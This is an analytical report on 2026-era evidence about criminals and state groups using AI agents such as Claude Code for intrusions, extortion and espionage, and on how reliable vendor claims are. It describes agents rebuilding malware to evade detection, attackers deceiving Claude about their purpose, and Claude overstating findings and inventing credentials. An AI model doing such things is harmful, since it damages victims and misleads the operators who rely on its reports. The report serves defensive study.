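Sysdig's claim to have found the first documented case of agentic ransomware has no independent confirmation. Brandefense, another security company, notes in *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) that only one vendor reported the incident and that no government agency or other authority has confirmed it. The AI Incident Database's *Langflow* page lists the attack but relies on Sysdig and uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly".

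Other critics accept Sysdig's observations but object to how people describe them. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complains that many second-hand reports overlooked the operator. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, but writers soon applied the name to the agent. Walton worries that this shifts the blame from criminals to software and makes people think that such attacks choose their own targets.

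Clark largely agrees about the human's role, telling CyberScoop that "a human still set up and pointed the operation." That person also provided the servers and chose the victim. Clark maintains that the model's own decisions drove the attack from end to end, but by this Clark means only the stages after the operator had set everything up.

Walton also thinks the operator was unskilled, because nobody made sure to save the decryption key and the note didn't give the operator's own Bitcoin address. Sysdig left open whether the address was the operator's. The point about the key is sound, but it also limits what the attack can show about extortion, since victims have less reason to pay if they hear that the criminal can't restore their data. The operator may have noticed this problem, because ENCFORGE, the ransomware from the second attack, protects its keys in a way that lets the attacker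 recover them.

If Walton is right, the case also supports one of Sysdig's conclusions. Clark argues that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware, and an amateur who destroyed a production database would be an example. But the attacker already had the administrator password to a database that was open to the internet. Criminals have long extorted the owners of such databases on a large scale, and Clark's report mentions earlier campaigns that reused the same contact details across thousands of victims.

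Hutchins objects more broadly to claims about AI attacks, although his article doesn't mention JADEPUFFER. Attackers automated most of their work decades ago, and in his view a simple script could do much of what they still do by hand inside a company's network. Most haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough, and they can buy ready-made criminal services for less than it would cost to build something with AI. He cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. The Marimo attacker needed more than an hour to use the first stolen credential.

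Speed is therefore a poor reason to call either of Sysdig's cases new, and the agent's ability to recover from surprises is a better one. A script could have encrypted and deleted the database's contents once it had the password, but it would have had more trouble with Nacos, where the owner had changed the well-known signing key and the first new administrator account didn't work.

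## Misuse seen by AI companies on their own platforms

The company that runs an attacker's model can see the agent's instructions, which Sysdig could not see in the JADEPUFFER case. The company can also follow much of the attack, because the output of the agent's tools goes back to the model. Its records may therefore contain stolen passwords, parts of stolen files and lists of the victim's machines.

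These records are often incomplete. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters in October 2025 that attackers who use several models leave investigators with "just a glimpse" of how they use each one, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom use only one platform. The company may also never learn whether a victim paid a ransom. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the activity appears under the key owner's name.

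Anthropic has published several detailed cases of agents used in intrusions. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases can therefore show what attackers have done with Claude, but not how often.

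### The data-extortion operator of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic mentions thefts from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, but doesn't say how many organisations lost data.

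The operator had written a guide for Claude Code with preferred methods and a way of ranking targets. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins, it identified important servers, collected passwords and advised the operator on how to gain permissions and reach other machines. According to Anthropic, Claude itself decided how best to get into a network, which data to copy and how to word the demands.

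Claude also did much of the extortion work that criminals usually do themselves. It read the victims' financial records to work out a suitable ransom, then wrote notes that quoted exact figures from those records and gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It drew up "profit plans" that compared several ways to make money from the same theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or extorting individual people named in it. Anthropic gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but writes in another that some exceeded $500,000. It does not report any payments.

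Anthropic's descriptions of the operator's role have changed in emphasis. In August 2025 it wrote that AI was making both strategic and tactical decisions. Three months later, when reporting a more automated case, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the earlier case. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an operator can supervise every step and still let the model choose which data to steal. The documents printed in the August report can't show how closely this operator supervised Claude, because they are simulated examples, not the originals.

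### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed suspicious activity and spent the next ten days mapping it. They attributed it to a group they call GTG-1002, which they have high confidence the Chinese state sponsors. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and the investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Anthropic made the campaign public that November, and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is its full account.

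The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to sub-agents and kept track of the results over several days. The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers use, and the group's developers worked mostly on connecting them. The group also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

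| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Picked the organisation and entered it into the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| First access | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the break-in |
| Credential theft and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out where each one was valid | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on sensitive systems |
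| Exfiltration | Searched databases and sorted the data by intelligence value | Decided how much to take and keep |
| Documentation | Recorded the progress of the attack | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

Anthropic says Claude typically needed one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit, break in and look around, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Stealing a database typically took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. In the database theft, Claude had already downloaded the results when the operator approved the final selection, so the operator may have decided only what the group kept. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic estimates that operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

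Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which took some of the time the agents had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By 2026, some attackers had automated part of the checking. A Russian-speaking criminal that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used a system that retested each finding before adding it to a report.

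### The 80 to 90 percent figure

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. In the full report, Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical" work but describes the humans' 10 to 20 percent as a share of "total effort". In the shorter announcement, Claude's 80 to 90 percent is a share of the whole campaign. Anthropic bases the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not publish the calculation.

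The operator's share of the work depends heavily on the unit of measurement. If one instruction from an operator sets off 500 requests by the agents, the operator has made about 0.2 percent of the requests but may have done all the planning. Measured by time, the operator's share in Anthropic's two examples is between 1 and 14 percent. Those times don't include building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Including it would lower Claude's share, but the amount is unknown because nobody has published how many hours it took.

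Anthropic also treats the operation's speed as proof that Claude acted autonomously. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day. Nobody could have typed requests that fast, but a fixed program could have sent Claude the same series of small questions about every target, leaving it little to decide. Anthropic's description of Claude's choices is better evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude worked out for itself which stolen credentials opened which systems, for instance, and adapted its exploits to the flaws it had found.

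Claude also took in far more text than it wrote. Anthropic says this confirms that Claude was analysing stolen data and not writing explanations for a person. This argument is weaker, because a model that summarises long documents for a person also takes in much more text than it writes.

Some of what Klein told CyberScoop suggests that people played a substantial role. After Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing them. The group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Agents could have continued through the night, so these hours suggest that the operation needed people to be working too. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, and called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

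### Critics of the 2025 report

Within days, security researchers complained that they could not check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file names that defenders can look for on their networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who made the same complaint and summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

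Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This gave those defenders some help. Publishing the indicators would not have resolved the argument about the percentage, because an indicator such as an internet address can help identify an attacker but can't show whether a person or a model chose each step. Logs of the kind Tentler asked for could provide more evidence of who or what chose them.

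Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was. Anthropic had partly answered these questions by describing the approval points and the invented findings, but it gave no error rate and no comparison with ordinary tools. Beaumont thought existing tools could already do what the report described.

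Others questioned the motives of Anthropic and the hackers. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and ended the report by recommending that security teams try AI for defence. But if it had only wanted to advertise Claude, it would hardly have drawn attention to the credentials that Claude made up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have found that Claude Code worked better than the alternatives.

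### Russian espionage with automated workflows

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in its intrusion cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no such activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

One of the attackers, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators wrote reusable instructions that agents followed to do jobs such as setting up servers, sending deceptive emails and collecting data. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. When security software detected the group's malware, agents modified and rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

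The group was especially interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days reverse-engineering the software with Claude's help, and identified the suppliers and an unannounced product. It also took over the central account server of a North African government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. Claude extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which would otherwise have taken the group's analysts a long time.

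Microsoft investigated part of the same campaign from the victims' side. Its report, *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published about six weeks before Anthropic's, describes attackers who tampered with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar places in several countries and redirected travellers to servers that stole their logins or delivered malware. Microsoft attributes the attacks to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard.

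Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it noticed that many used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected a break-in at a shared service. That suspicion fits Anthropic's finding that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels.

Microsoft's evidence on the use of AI is less independent. Its analysts found that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, and they inferred from the style and comments of one malicious program that AI may have helped to write it. But they thank Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and do not say which company's evidence supports the finding about AI.

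### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money to keep it private. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for several groups of criminals it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The groups had their own tools and methods and relied on agents to different degrees.

One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's cloud login system. The tokens came from over 40 corporate tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in that system. A token shows that a user has already logged in, so a thief can sometimes use one to get in without a password. Anthropic reports that this took about 34 hours and that AI agents did nearly all the work.

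Anthropic does not explain how it measured the agents' share, so "nearly all" is as hard to check as "80 to 90 percent". The number of tokens is easier to establish because investigators can count them, but it does not show how many break-ins occurred, since tokens expire and a thief may never use them.

In other cases the affiliates worked faster or took more. They used a single token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. They copied over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. An attack on another software provider exposed data from thousands of its customers. Claude had a more limited role in that attack, helping the attacker understand the provider's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk.

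Anthropic observed that the operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and left it to study the system, write and run programs, and summarise the results. This is evidence that agents can replace detailed knowledge of each victim's network. It is weaker evidence that agents turn beginners into capable criminals, because ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts.

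GTG-50029 is a better example from the report of what one person can do. This French-speaking activist targeted political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Anthropic presents the activist as a low-level attacker whom AI had made much more dangerous. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The description of the campaign gives no baseline for what the activist could already do without Claude.

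### What the operators still decided

In most of the intrusion operations in the September 2026 report, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack. Yet Anthropic concludes that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to profit from those results.

The division of work between people and agents varied a lot. A person made each targeting decision for GTG-20006, but agents ran commands on victims' networks and collected credentials. Some of GTG-50014's agents broke into several organisations in parallel and worked for hours or days with little supervision. These operations are close to the third level of the scale introduced earlier, where a human sets the goal and reviews the results. GTG-1002's operators kept more control, because they also had to approve the break-in and the use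 of stolen credentials.

The jobs that ran without human involvement were more routine. GTG-20006 used scheduled programs to renew stolen tokens and empty victims' cloud storage. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two university students, had 13 agents that regularly collected public documents from military and government websites. It also used agents to survey networks around the world and look for unknown flaws in security products. When those agents found a way in, the operators usually took a direct part in the break-in, with Claude's help.

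More automated attacks did not necessarily do more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a human directed every step. Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly reduces the work an attack takes, so criminals can target organisations that previously would not have been worth the effort. This is plausible, but confirming it would require counts of such victims from before and after attackers began using agents.

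### How the later cases affect the criticism

Anthropic has addressed some of the complaints about its 2025 report. The September 2026 report contains indicators of compromise, and Martin writes that security experts have largely applauded it. Anthropic also now largely agrees with Beaumont that the techniques are familiar, but argues that the amount of labour they take has changed.

The choice of an American model also looks less strange now that Russian spies and another Chinese-speaking group have used Claude. Anthropic is no longer the only source for the claim that attackers let agents carry out large parts of an intrusion, because Sysdig and Google have since reported such attacks from their own evidence.

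The 80 to 90 percent figure is still unconfirmed. The later cases can make it more believable, but they can't verify it because they involve other attackers and frameworks. Klein's description of GTG-1002 as an operation that let one person do the work of about ten is easier to understand, but it is also an estimate.

Critics who want more disclosure depend on companies being willing to publish. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the attacks are known only because Anthropic investigated them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

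### Reports from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's reports contain much less about agents. The cyber cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include a phishing operation and Russian-speaking malware developers. The eight case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, covert influence operations and one instance of "virtual targeting". None is an intrusion run by an agent. OpenAI, like Anthropic, chooses which cases to publish, so attackers may still have tried such intrusions with its models.

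In March 2026, Microsoft reported that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, while people kept control of targets and deployment. After breaking in, attackers typically used AI to help them understand the victim's network and fix their own tools. Microsoft's analysts had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use, which they attributed to agents' unreliability and the risks to attackers' operations. The most advanced example they gave was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used agents to create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy malware.

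A month later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described attacks as typically having a human in the loop rather than being run by fully autonomous AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's cases, almost all of which also had a human in the loop. The two companies disagree mainly about how much the agents did between the human's decisions and how common such operations were.

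Some of that disagreement comes from what each company can see. Microsoft protects a very large number of computers, email accounts and cloud services, so it is well placed to judge what most attackers do. But if an attacker's model runs elsewhere, Microsoft sees only the resulting activity and could easily miss the agent behind it. Anthropic sees the agent's reasoning and actions, but only when attackers use Claude, and it publishes the most striking cases.

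Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the two companies' accounts. Microsoft made both statements by early April 2026, while Anthropic's report includes activity up to August. By the end of July, Microsoft had described a campaign in which AI supported a significant portion of the operations.

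## Cases and counts from incident responders

Unlike Anthropic, incident responders rarely have the attacker's exchanges with a model. They investigate break-ins for the victims, and normally have to infer from the victim's logs and files whether the attacker used an AI agent.

In 2026, incident responders described several intrusions in which they believe AI agents carried out much of the attack. The most detailed accounts come from Mandiant, which is Google's incident-response business, and Unit 42, its counterpart at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

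### What the victim's logs show

Logs record events such as logins, commands and network connections, but some logs may be gone by the time anyone looks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant in 2025. Attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed them. In espionage cases the median was 122 days, which is longer than the 90 days for which organisations commonly keep logs. Some attackers hid for nearly 400 days in network equipment that has little storage and can't run ordinary security software.

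Even complete logs don't show who or what chose each command. If an agent runs on the attacker's own computer, responders have to rely on indirect signs such as the pace of the commands or the style of the code.

Responders have better evidence when the attacker runs agents inside the victim's systems, because the agents' instructions and notes may remain there. The Mandiant and Unit 42 cases both seem to be of this kind. They may not be typical, since responders could easily miss agents that leave no files on the victim's systems.

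### The six-hour credential theft

Mandiant investigated a credential theft that took less than six hours in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, probably motivated by money, got into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up an agentic framework there. From that cloud, the agents looked for flaws in other organisations' systems and collected thousands of credentials.

The attacker supplied the goal, the AI coding chatbot, its instructions and the playbooks. According to CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors as they occurred and switched between internet addresses, which makes an attacker harder to block. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the attacker also used the chatbot and its instructions to plan and build the operation.

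Accounts differ slightly on the human's role. SiliconANGLE writes that the error-fixing and the address changes ran without an operator. CyberInsider says only that the agents didn't need continuous human input, and Mitchell refers to "little manual input", so someone may have been watching and stepping in. ITPro reports that agents also compromised the first victim's cloud, while SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider report that the attacker broke in first and assembled the framework afterwards.

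The six hours probably exclude some of the preparation. SiliconANGLE calls the playbooks preconfigured, which suggests that the attacker had them before the intrusion began. Writing them may have taken a person days or a model minutes.

According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the campaign was significant for its speed and independence but saw no new hacking technique in it. Criminals have long used scripts to search the internet for exposed passwords and keys, so collecting thousands of credentials in an afternoon is not remarkable in itself. The agents mainly saved the time someone normally spends writing and repairing such a script.

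The extent of the harm from the theft is unclear because neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider reports how many organisations the credentials belonged to, how many of the credentials still worked, or what the attacker did with them.

John Hultquist of Google expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Faster attacks would change little for many victims, because an organisation that takes 14 days to notice an intruder is too late whether the attack lasts six hours or a week. They matter more to organisations that watch their networks closely and could have stopped a slower attacker halfway.

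### Unit 42's ransomware case

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an extortion attack on an unnamed company. The attacker used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally need about two weeks to do the same.

The attacker got in through a company's public API, which lets other programs use the company's services. One agent then mapped the company's internal services while others searched its code for passwords and tokens that developers had left there. Some of the tokens gave access to the system where the company stored its secrets, and the attacker took administrator credentials from it. The attacker hijacked the automated process that builds and tests the company's software and used it to copy keys that gave access to the company's cloud, including its AI services.

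The attacker tried to hide backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud infrastructure, but the code repository's strict rules about changes to those files blocked the attempt. The agents did leave several overlapping ways back in, including login keys, cloud identities and containers that restart automatically. Defenders who found one of these would still have to find the others. Unit 42 points out that agents can maintain and test many such footholds at the same time, which would be tedious for a person.

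In Unit 42's account, a human attacker set the objectives and made the "consequential decisions", while specialised AI agents carried out the tasks, shared their results and changed their plans as they went. The account opens by saying that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but it describes the agents at work only after the first access. The case is close to the third level of human involvement, at which a person sets the goal and reviews the results.

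The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses the attack had exploited. Unit 42 doesn't explain the audit's purpose, but the two sides were negotiating over a ransom, so it may have been meant to convince the company of how much the attacker had reached.

### The attacker's statement and the logs

During those negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that the attack had used frontier models, the most capable ones available, and agentic frameworks made for attacks. Responders rarely hear about methods from attackers themselves. Such statements are unreliable, because a criminal demanding a ransom wants to seem formidable and can easily claim to command a team of AI agents.

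The traces on the company's systems support part of the claim. Unit 42 saw parallel calls to several frontier models, possibly because the attacker was using the company's own AI services by then. It also found structured text files that carried information between agents and from one session to the next. Other traces included scripts with user-interface elements, which Unit 42 is highly confident AI had produced.

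The scripts are the weakest of these signs, because a person could have run them, as with the AI-written code in the JADEPUFFER attack. The text files are stronger evidence, because an attacker working alone has little reason to write formal handover notes, while an agent with limited memory needs them to continue where another agent stopped. The text files and the parallel calls together make it likely that agents did much of the work.

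The traces are not enough to determine how much the person decided, and Unit 42 does not say whether its description of the person's role comes from the logs or from the attacker.

### The two-week estimate

Unit 42's comparison with human teams is hard to evaluate because Unit 42 doesn't explain how it arrived at two weeks. The attacker was at least 34 times as fast if that means working around the clock (336 hours), but at least eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour days. The comparison also depends on the number of people, because Unit 42 has in mind a coordinated effort by several red teams, which are groups of security professionals who simulate attacks.

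Red teams are also an odd standard for criminals, because a red team's clients usually require it to stay within agreed limits, avoid damage and document its work, which takes time. A comparison with other extortion attacks on similar companies would be more useful, and Unit 42 has probably investigated many such attacks.

The figure of 50 techniques may not be comparable with the 227 that ATT&CK lists for company networks. Unit 42's table of examples includes at least one sub-technique, a narrower variant that the 227 do not include. If the two numbers are comparable, the attacker used more than a fifth of the catalogue. A long list of techniques is also a poor measure of danger, as Anthropic's investigators have argued.

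Unit 42 calls the incident a ransomware attack but doesn't report whether the attacker encrypted any files, how much data left the network or whether the company paid. The report ends by promoting Unit 42's own service for defending against AI-driven attacks, which is a reason to treat the two-week estimate as a rough judgement. The blocked backdoors and the text files are specific observations, and the promotion is no reason to doubt them.

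Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports a case from the security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker used agentic AI against a cloud environment and finished in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Sygnia and Unit 42 both reported that AI saved attackers time, but both comparisons depend on the responders' own estimates of how long people would need.

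### The Spanish notification

In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. European law requires companies to report most such breaches to a data protection agency, so the case became public without a security company choosing to publicize it.

TIC's en la Web's *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (2026) summarises the notification. Someone used an agent to look for vulnerabilities in generic files. The agent logged in successfully and explored the application on its own, then changed personal data and opened invoices. El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* cites AEPD sources as saying the agent used a well-known language model.

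Little else about the attack is public. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which company was the victim, identified the model or found the attacker. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on September 17 that an investigation was still under way. *Un agente de IA protagoniza un ciberataque en España* (Corpas, 2026) describes the agent's actions in a Spanish verb form that journalists use for unconfirmed reports.

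That caution is justified because a notification is the victim's own account, and companies often file it before they have finished investigating, since the law gives them only 72 hours. Many correct it later. The AEPD's *informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) counts 185 modifications to notifications in June 2026.

It is also unclear how the company knew that the attacker had used a well-known model, because ordinary web logs don't show who or what wrote a request. The agent may have identified itself, as some commercial agents do when they visit a website, but an attacker can easily fake such a label. The official account therefore supports the claim that a company reported an attack by an agent, but doesn't yet establish that an agent carried one out. The phrase "first notification" also doesn't mean that this was the first such attack in Spain.

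Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*, reports the agency's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known malicious techniques faster, more adaptable and easier to use on a large scale.

### How far AI caused the breaches of 2025

A handful of cases can't show how common such intrusions are. Mandiant can judge this better because it investigates many breaches each year. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". In its experience, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures.

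Google sells defences against AI-driven attacks and would have had a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes the statement more credible.

Still, the statement is about what caused the breaches, and an agent can exploit a human failure just as a person can. In the Unit 42 case, developers had left passwords in their code, and the attacker needed no zero-day. An analyst could reasonably blame that breach on a basic failure even though agents carried out most of the intrusion.

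Mandiant's figures on how attackers got in also don't distinguish agents from human attackers. In 2025, attackers exploited software flaws in 32 percent of intrusions, deceived people by telephone in 11 percent, used access from an earlier compromise in 10 percent, and used email phishing in 6 percent. Both agents and humans can exploit flaws and write deceptive emails.

Speed doesn't distinguish intrusions run by agents from those run by people. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often hand their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between the first access and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The cause is not agents but the first group's growing practice of installing the second group's malware during the break-in, so that everything is ready when the second group connects.

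### Google's changing assessment in 2026

Google's public statements changed quickly over the following months. In February 2026, its analysts had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI. On April 28, Mitchell (2026) reported remarks by Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. Joyce said defenders had not yet widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale, but expected them "very, very soon".

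That statement does not rule out that attackers were already using agents against a few chosen targets, or on a large scale with people directing the work. Joyce described a more common pattern, in which attackers who once had to stop and research their next step, sometimes for days, now asked an AI system for guidance during the operation. The six-hour credential theft took place in the same quarter as Joyce's remarks.

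Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "the industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. This could be true even if agents ran very few intrusions, because attackers also use generative models to write emails and fix code.

Google's September report on the six-hour case included a caveat that two news outlets reported differently. SiliconANGLE writes that Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. CyberInsider limits the caveat to pipelines that discover and exploit zero-days from end to end. If CyberInsider's version is right, Google might already have seen fully autonomous attacks that used known flaws.

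In the same month, Mandiant (2026) described the model in the latest attacks as "a participant rather than an advisor". By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group had referred to several recent intrusions in which attackers used agentic frameworks such as ARTEX, and in November it announced exploit_agent.

These statements show that agent-run intrusions were probably rare in 2025 and probably became more common during 2026, but not by how much. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because Google's analysts learned over the year what traces to look for.

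Hultquist said in September that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." The remark is sometimes useful as a warning, but it doesn't help estimate how many intrusions AI agents run from start to finish, because Hultquist presented it as an assumption and it covers even a criminal who has a chatbot translate one email.

### The rise in zero-days

Zero-day counts have risen most visibly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's annual totals up to 2025, and Otto reports the company's monthly figures for 2026.

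| Period | Zero-days that attackers exploited | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 | Charrier and colleagues |
| Earlier in 2026 | Not given | 11 | Otto |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 | Otto |

Charrier and colleagues took the 2025 total as a sign that the number of exploited zero-days was levelling off, since it fell within the range of 60 to 100 they had recorded over the previous four years. That no longer looks right, because if the average of 11 a month held from January to July, attackers had exploited about 99 zero-days by the end of August, almost as many as in all of 2023, the record year.

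A single month is weak evidence of a lasting change. Attackers often combine several flaws in one attack, so zero-days tend to appear in clusters. The earlier average of 11 is stronger evidence because it covers a longer period, and it was already well above the 2025 level.

AI is a plausible reason for the increase, since language models have become good at finding flaws. But Google counts a zero-day only after someone notices attackers using it, and defenders who search with AI may be noticing more of them. Spies and sellers of surveillance software were finding zero-days long before language models existed. Even in 2025, according to Kutscher, attackers began exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days, on average, before its maker released a fix.

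Google's zero-day count is even less informative about agents. It records flaws, and attackers may use one flaw against a single diplomat or thousands of companies. An attacker can also find a flaw with AI and then carry out the intrusion by hand. The agents in the JADEPUFFER attack and the Unit 42 case, meanwhile, did plenty of damage without a zero-day. Even exploit_agent, the most automated system Google has reported, works from security updates, so software makers have already fixed the flaws it learns to exploit. Such attacks could become more common without raising Google's count.

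### Why nobody knows the share

The published figures don't measure the share of intrusions that agents run. Measuring it would require taking a representative sample of intrusions and determining whether an agent ran each one.

Some counts from incident responders include any involvement of AI. TechInformed reports that CrowdStrike found attackers had exploited legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. In such cases the AI may belong to the victim. Mandiant describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had tampered with, and the attacker used the package to steal the developer's access tokens. A worm (a program that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud then spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole secrets and source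 code. AI was essential to the break-in, but the worm spread on its own, so few people would call this an intrusion run by an AI agent.

Sysdig's figure of more than 100 attackers who use agents is more relevant, but it counts attackers rather than intrusions, and one attacker may be responsible for one intrusion or hundreds. Sysdig also doesn't say how many other attackers it tracks.

The AEPD received 4,494 breach notifications between July 2025 and June 2026. The first notification to mention an agent, and the only one so far, came in September. These figures don't give a meaningful rate of agent use in intrusions, because the total includes accidents such as a lost laptop or an email to the wrong person and leaves out intrusions that expose no personal data. A company that fails to recognise an agent also has no reason to mention one.

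The same total can rise because a single breach at a shared supplier leads many of its customers to file separate notifications. Notifications jumped from 287 in February 2026 to 786 in March and stayed above 500 a month until June, compared with 227 in June 2025. The monthly totals don't show whether a supplier breach caused this increase, so it may not reflect the use of AI agents.

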